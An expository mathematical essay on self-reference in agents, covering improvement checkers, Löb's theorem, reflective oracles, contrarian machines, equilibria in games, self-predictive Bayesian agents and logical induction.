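A checker that always halts cannot correctly judge every proposed improvement to a program. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider such a checker, which decides whether a new program should replace the current one. They give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program scores 0. The checker's contrarian is a program that outputs 0 if the checker accepts it and 1 if the checker rejects it, so the checker either accepts a program that is no better or rejects one that is. A checker that tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time is also impossible.

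The theorem rules out a checker that never accepts a bad change and never misses an improvement. A checker can still meet the first condition alone, for example by rejecting every change. It can meet both if we measure the score over a limited number of steps and consider only a fixed number of proposals, because it can then test them all. But Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of changes that each raise the limited score and lower the true one, so an agent can get steadily worse while passing every test.

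Löb's theorem does not apply in the same way to agents that weigh probabilities instead of demanding proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use this to sketch conditions under which an agent has no incentive to rewrite itself. Their first result is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. They assume that payoffs depend only on an agent's behavior, not on its programming. A policy that includes self-rewriting then has the same expected payoff as one that produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything in advance, which leaves no later decision to trust.

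Demski and colleagues' second result is about an agent that chooses each response separately and so can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and we erase its memory of the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably pressed red the first time, it presses red again. It would have done better to rewrite itself beforehand as an agent that always presses green. To prove that the agent will leave itself alone, they have to assume that it never faces problems like this. They write that its trust in itself then rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

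## Agents that give probabilities to their own actions

An agent that cannot prove what it will do may still be able to give each of its options a probability. This makes contrarians less troublesome, because reversing a prediction has a fixed point among probabilities, though it has none when the only predictions are yes and no. If an agent does A with probability 1 − q whenever someone predicts A with probability q, then a prediction of 1/2 is correct. The difficulty is finding correct predictions for every agent, including agents that consult the predictor.

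### What a reflective oracle answers

In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano describe an imaginary device that does this. It answers questions about machines that resemble our registers but can also toss coins and consult the device itself. A *query* consists of a machine M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and it asks, "Does M affirm with probability above p?" The device is a *reflective oracle* if it meets these conditions for every machine that halts with probability 1:

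- If M affirms with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M affirms with probability less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If M affirms with probability exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random with any odds.

For example, if M tosses a fair coin and affirms on heads, the oracle must answer yes when p is 0.4 and no when p is 0.6, but it may give either answer when p is 0.5. When the oracle chooses at random, it chooses again on each call, even if a machine repeats the same query.

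Some machines have a nonzero probability of running forever. For such a machine M, the oracle must answer yes if M affirms with probability above p, and no if M denies with probability above 1 − p. Suppose M affirms with probability 0.3, denies with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer yes when p is below 0.3 and no when p is above 0.5, and it may give either answer when p is in between.

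For an ordinary register that never halts on its input, like L on 3, the oracle is free to give either answer at every p. So if we ask about register i on x with p = 1/2, the oracle returns the register's verdict if there is one, and either answer if there is none. This is consistent guessing, which no ordinary register can do, although the oracle's guesses may change from one call to the next.

### The contrarian's probability must be 1/2

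Consider a contrarian that gets its own description from the recursion theorem and asks the oracle, "Do I affirm with probability above 1/2?" If the answer is yes it denies, and if the answer is no it affirms. Let y be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The contrarian then affirms with probability 1 − y, and there are three cases:

| Oracle's chance of yes | Contrarian's chance of affirming | What the definition requires |
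|---|---|---|
| y above 1/2 | below 1/2 | always no, so y = 0 |
| y below 1/2 | above 1/2 | always yes, so y = 1 |
| y = 1/2 | 1/2 | nothing |

Each of the first two rows leads to a contradiction, so every reflective oracle must answer this query with a fair coin toss, and the contrarian must answer yes half the time.

The value 1/2 comes from the threshold in the query. If the contrarian asks about 0.9 instead, the same reasoning shows that it affirms with probability 0.9 and that the oracle answers yes with probability 0.1. The two probabilities need not add up to 1. Suppose a contrarian asks about 1/2 twice and affirms only if both answers are no. It still has to affirm with probability 1/2, so if y is the probability that the oracle answers yes, then (1 − y)² = 1/2 and y is about 0.29.

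A compliant machine, which outputs whatever the oracle answers, has too many solutions. It can affirm with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, and the probability can vary from one reflective oracle to another. The same difficulty arose earlier with an agent that complies with predictions.

The oracle always gives an answer, but it is not sound. The contrarian affirms with probability exactly 1/2, so the true answer to "Do I affirm with probability above 1/2?" is no. Half of the oracle's answers to that question are therefore false. The oracle can also answer yes about a register that runs forever.

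### Why such an oracle exists

The definition is circular, since a machine's probabilities depend on the oracle and the oracle's answers depend on those probabilities. We therefore need a proof that some oracle satisfies it. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this with an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

The construction starts with an arbitrary candidate, which lists each query's chance of yes and each machine's chance of affirming, and then revises it. Each query's chance of yes becomes 1 if its machine's listed chance of affirming is above the query's threshold p, 0 if it is below p, and anything from 0 to 1 if it equals p. Each machine's chance of affirming is recalculated from what the machine does on its next step. A candidate that is one of its own possible revisions gives a reflective oracle.

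Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a candidate because every candidate has at least one permitted revision, any mixture of two permitted revisions is also permitted, and the set of permitted revisions includes its boundary.

We can draw the contrarian's case as a graph with y on the horizontal axis and the revised value on the vertical axis. The graph is at height 1 to the left of 1/2 and at height 0 to the right. At 1/2 it includes the vertical line from 1 to 0, because the oracle has a free choice there. A fixed point is a place where the graph meets the diagonal, and the vertical line meets it at height 1/2. The proof depends on the oracle's freedom to randomise, because if the oracle had to give a definite yes or no at the threshold, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and miss the diagonal.

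### What the oracle costs

No ordinary machine can compute a reflective oracle's probabilities to any accuracy we ask for. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) argue this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, using another contrarian. Suppose a program could compute, to within 1/3, the chance that the oracle answers yes to any query. A machine could then compute this chance for the query about itself at 1/2, deny if the result is above 1/2, and affirm otherwise. This machine tosses no coins, so it affirms with probability 0 or 1, and the oracle must answer its query with a definite no or yes. An error of up to 1/3 is too small to confuse the two. The machine would therefore do the opposite of the oracle's correct answer, which is impossible.

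The difference between this machine and the earlier contrarian is that it computes the oracle's probability, whereas the contrarian only receives a sample.

Some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that a procedure can approximate their probabilities ever more closely without bounding the remaining error. Leike and colleagues find one by a search. At stage k, the search assigns each of the first k queries a probability of yes, using only multiples of 1/2^k. It then runs the machines in those queries for k steps and rejects the list of probabilities if the results already contradict it. If no list at the next stage both passes this test and stays close enough to the current one, the search goes back and tries another list. Because a reflective oracle exists and each stage has finitely many possible lists, some sequence of lists can be continued forever. The search eventually settles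 on each list in such a sequence.

They also prove that no single machine can decide whether programs halt whichever reflective oracle it is given. If one could, it would succeed with the limit computable oracle. A machine that can decide halting can compute anything limit computable to any accuracy, so this machine could compute the oracle's chance of answering yes about the machine itself and reverse it, which we have just seen is impossible.

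The proof does not rule out a specially chosen reflective oracle that reveals which programs halt. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that we can choose any values for the free answers about a machine that never halts. We could use these answers to store the solution to the halting problem. Their observation also implies that not all reflective oracles are limit computable.

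### What randomising hides

A "no" about an ordinary register may mean that the register denies, or that it runs forever and the oracle chose the answer freely. If repeated calls give different answers, the register cannot have halted, because a verdict would have forced the answer. But we can't tell from identical answers whether the oracle had a choice.

A machine could still submit the contrarian's query a thousand times and find that the oracle answers yes about half the time. It could also vary p and, by repeated halving, estimate the contrarian's probability of affirming to any desired precision. But it cannot confirm in a finite time that this probability is exactly 1/2.

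A more elaborate contrarian asks the oracle whether its own probability of affirming is above 0.4 and whether it is above 0.6. The machine affirms if the answers are yes and no, respectively, and otherwise denies. Its probability of affirming cannot lie strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, because the machine would then always affirm. But the probability can consistently be 0, 0.4 or 0.6. At 0.4, for instance, the oracle answers the first question yes 40% of the time and always answers the second no. Wherever the thresholds are set, the oracle may give either answer when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question.

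### Choosing an action

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that picks the better of two actions. The agent rates outcomes from 0 to 1. Let u0 and u1 be the expected ratings of actions 0 and 1. A machine simulates the world with each action and then affirms with probability (u1 − u0 + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this machine affirms with probability above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes.

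In their example, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If we rate these at 1 and 0.75, the machine affirms with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20. The agent compares the options by inserting each action into a model of the world rather than searching for proofs of sentences like "if I take $5, I get $5", so it avoids spurious proofs. However, someone has to supply a model in which the action can be replaced.

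The world may contain other agents that use the same oracle. In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player tried to run the other's program before choosing, neither would ever finish. With the oracle, each player makes a single call. Suppose the first player were more likely to choose heads. The second would then certainly choose tails, so the first would too, which contradicts the assumption. The other unequal cases fail similarly, so both players choose each side half the time, and all the randomness comes from the oracle.

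This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for each equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each must keep left or right. With some reflective oracles both keep left, with others both keep right, and with others each chooses at random. The oracle therefore helps coordinate the players. Wyeth and colleagues say it is hard to justify assuming that all players share one oracle, although they suggest the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

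### Learning to predict agents like oneself

So far the agents know the game and one another's programs. A *Bayesian* agent starts instead with a list of hypotheses, gives each a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as it observes. It learns to predict the other players if it gives their actual strategies positive probability from the start. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a *grain of truth*.

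A grain of truth is hard to arrange when the other players are also Bayesian. Each player needs a class of strategies that includes the best responses of players who are themselves uncertain over that class. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the class can consist of the strategies "cooperate until day t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best response to uncertainty about t is another strategy of this form. But if we add "do what the other player did last time" to the class, the best response may fall outside it. The class of all computable strategies fails too, because the best response to uncertainty over it is generally not computable.

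Leike and colleagues solve the problem with the class of strategies that a machine can compute using a given reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy and the best responses of Bayesian agents whose hypotheses cover the class. If a machine in the class runs forever, the answers the oracle is free to choose assign the missing probability to the machine's possible outputs, so every machine yields a complete set of predictions.

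A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play when the agents don't know which game they are in. Suppose the first player in repeated matching pennies always plays heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. The second player would do better to vary its choices. But each player may have started out nearly certain that departing from its current pattern would end its rewards permanently. Neither player therefore tries anything else, and neither learns that this belief is false.

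Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing nearly a best response approaches 1, even in a computable game they did not know at the start. Wyeth and colleagues show that if Bayesian agents that do not experiment know which repeated game they are playing, their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

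An impossibility result from 2001 appears to conflict with this. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that if we add small random amounts to the payoffs in a game like matching pennies, the two options almost never have exactly equal value. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and leaves no room for such arbitrary changes. They add that the oracle's free answers about machines that do not halt can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. This removes the contradiction, but the result then depends on a very precise balance that only the oracle can supply.

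### Agents that learn what they themselves will do

An agent can learn to predict its own future actions. *AIXI*, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, considers all computable environments, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans by searching through every course of action. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues replace this search with self-prediction in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has beliefs about which strategy it is following. At each step it chooses the action with the best expected result, assuming that it will later act as it predicts. It then learns from the action it took. Since each choice is at least as good as the predicted one, the agent is always learning to predict a slightly better version of itself.

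Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own strategy belongs to the class of strategies it considers, and they leave the choice of such a class to later work. This is the diagonal problem again, since a predictor of all the strategies in a class often does not belong to that class. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to supply a suitable class. The second assumption is a technical condition on how the agent would perform after actions it does not normally take. Nobody, including Wyeth and colleagues, has yet shown that this condition holds for any particular pair of classes.

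*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives the agent hypotheses about whole universes that contain it. The agent's beliefs about itself and about others are then connected, so its own action can be evidence about what similar agents will do. The paper shows that some connection is inevitable under its prior, which gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, because a universe in which two agents share a design has a shorter description than one in which they don't.

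This changes the result of some games, such as a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of itself. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues describe hold the other player's action fixed when they compare their own options, so they defect. An agent that treats its own action as evidence expects the copy to do whatever it does, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if their agents have a grain of truth, they come close to an equilibrium in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are connected with those of others. Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles to construct agents that have this grain of truth. Decision theorists have long disputed whether an agent ought to treat its own choice as evidence, and the theorem does not settle this. Agents that do treat it as evidence also violate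 Levi's strong thesis, because they have probabilities for their own present options while they choose.

### A predictor that belongs to its own class

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies prediction without actions. *Solomonoff induction* predicts the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s by combining the forecasts of many programs, giving shorter programs more weight. The ordinary version falls outside the class of computable forecasters it is meant to compete with, but with a reflective oracle, the combined predictor belongs to the same class as the forecasters it combines.

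This matters when only part of a sequence follows a rule. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits may be anything. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule. They choose the odd bits based on the predictor's own forecasts, in a way that repeatedly lowers its confidence in the rule.

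Kusum proves that the predictor with a reflective oracle always learns such rules. The proof compares it with a rival that copies its forecasts for the odd bits and follows the rule for the even ones. Because the predictor belongs to its own class, the rival does too. If the rival has a description of k bits, including a fixed overhead, the predictor gives any sequence at least 1/2^k of the probability that the rival gives it. The two differ only on even bits, where the rival gives the correct bit a probability of 1, so the product of the predictor's probabilities for the correct even bits never falls below 1/2^k. If k is 100, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, and 99% or less at most about 6,900 times.

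Kusum also shows that the predictor is *calibrated* on every sequence. If it keeps making forecasts of about 70%, for example, then about 70% of the bits it makes them for turn out to be 1. (To avoid sharp boundaries, forecasts near the edge of a range count for less.)

This result implies that the forecasts approach 1/2 on a contrarian sequence, in which each bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If the predictor gave 1 a probability above 0.6 infinitely often, every one of those bits would be 0, and the predictor would not be calibrated. The same argument works for any other level above 1/2, and a similar one works for any level below it. The predictor is calibrated on this sequence, even though the bit it gives the higher probability never occurs.

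Kusum also proves that there is an equally good predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in its class. This predictor stores each hypothesis's probabilities in its forecasts for histories that consist of a run of 1s followed by a single 0. It stores a probability r as the forecast (1 + r)/3, from which we can recover r. No sequence passes through more than one of these histories, so storing probabilities this way changes at most one forecast in any sequence. Whether the original predictor has the same property is an open question.

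### Logical induction

All these agents depend on an oracle that no machine can compute exactly. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead describes an ordinary algorithm that gives probabilities to sentences of arithmetic, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises them at each step. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) calls the algorithm "computable (though inefficient)".

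The design treats beliefs as prices in a market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, explains that a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A probability of 50% means anyone can buy or sell shares for 50 cents. A separate process gradually proves theorems, which settle what the shares are worth. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trader whose strategy is reasonably quick to compute can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

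This requirement has many consequences. If the algorithm kept giving low prices to a family of provable sentences with an easily recognised pattern, a trader could buy them all and grow rich, so the prices have to rise, often long before the sentences are proved. For claims like "the nth digit of π is 7", where n is too large for anyone to compute the digit in time, the price should settle near 10%.

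The algorithm sets its prices by combining a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget, into one trader and finding prices at which that trader cannot gain more than a tiny amount. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if traders change their orders gradually as prices change. A trader may buy more as a price falls further below 50 cents, but it may not switch suddenly from buying to selling. This restriction helps guarantee a fixed point, much as the reflective oracle's freedom at the threshold does.

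For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. If the price is 30 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, but if the price is 70 cents, the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 50 cents as n increases. With a different threshold, the price tends to that threshold.

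To see why, suppose the price was below 40 cents on infinitely many of these days. A trader could buy a share on one such day, wait until the theorem-prover settles the sentence, collect the $1, and buy again on a later day. It would make at least 60 cents each time and never risk more than 40 cents. Its profits would have no limit, which contradicts the definition of a logical inductor. If the price were instead too high on infinitely many days, a trader could profit in the same way by selling.

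The price also cannot settle permanently on one side of 50 cents. If it were below 50 cents every day from some point on, all the later sentences would be true, and a trader who bought one share at a time would again make unlimited profits. The truth of each sentence therefore depends on very small differences between its price and 50 cents, which no quick trader can exploit.

A logical inductor also trusts its later beliefs. On day n, the probability it gives a sentence, conditional on its giving that sentence a probability above 90% on some later day, is at least about 90%. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the algorithm never has to be certain that its later conclusions are true.

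The condition "above 90%" has to take effect gradually, so that a later probability only just above 90% gets almost no weight. Otherwise the sentence "my probability for this sentence on that later day will be below 90%" would be a counterexample. If the later probability is above 90%, the sentence is false, so the algorithm should not believe it on that assumption. With the gradual condition, the sentence is not a counterexample, because its later probability will be so close to 90% that the case gets almost no weight.

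These results describe what happens as the number of days grows, but give no date by which the prices will be good. The trust also extends only to later stages of the same algorithm, not to a successor with a different design. Kusum's calibration result is stronger in one respect, because it shows that the average error goes to zero, whereas the general result for logical inductors guarantees only that it keeps returning close to zero. However, Kusum's predictor receives each bit before forecasting the next, while logical inductors may not get a proof for a long time. They do as well as Kusum's predictor when the answers arrive soon enough.

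### Whether a forecast of 1/2 settles the question

The contrarian that consults a reflective oracle affirms half the time, so 1/2 is the true answer to how likely it is to affirm. That forecast doesn't help predict what it will do on a particular run. As with Bob and his printout, anyone who has seen the oracle's reply can predict the action every time.

With a logical inductor, nothing is random. The sentence for day 1,000 is either true or false, and its truth is fixed once that day's price is set. The theorem-prover settles the sentence later, when it is too late to affect that day's price. The price then moves towards $1 or $0, so 50 cents is only a temporary price.

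A forecast of 1/2 is wrong for some contrarians. Suppose someone tells Bob that he will choose A with probability q. Bob then chooses A if q is 1/2 or less, and B otherwise. If q is 1/2 or less, he is certain to choose A, so the correct probability is 1. If q is more than 1/2, he is certain to choose B, so the correct probability is 0. No announced number is correct, for the same reason that no announced verdict was.

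Some announced number would be correct if Bob's behaviour changed gradually with q. For example, if he chose A with probability 0.9 − 0.5q, the correct announcement would be 0.6. A reflective oracle can handle agents that change abruptly only because it never tells them its probabilities. It answers them with yes or no, and at the threshold its answer may be random.
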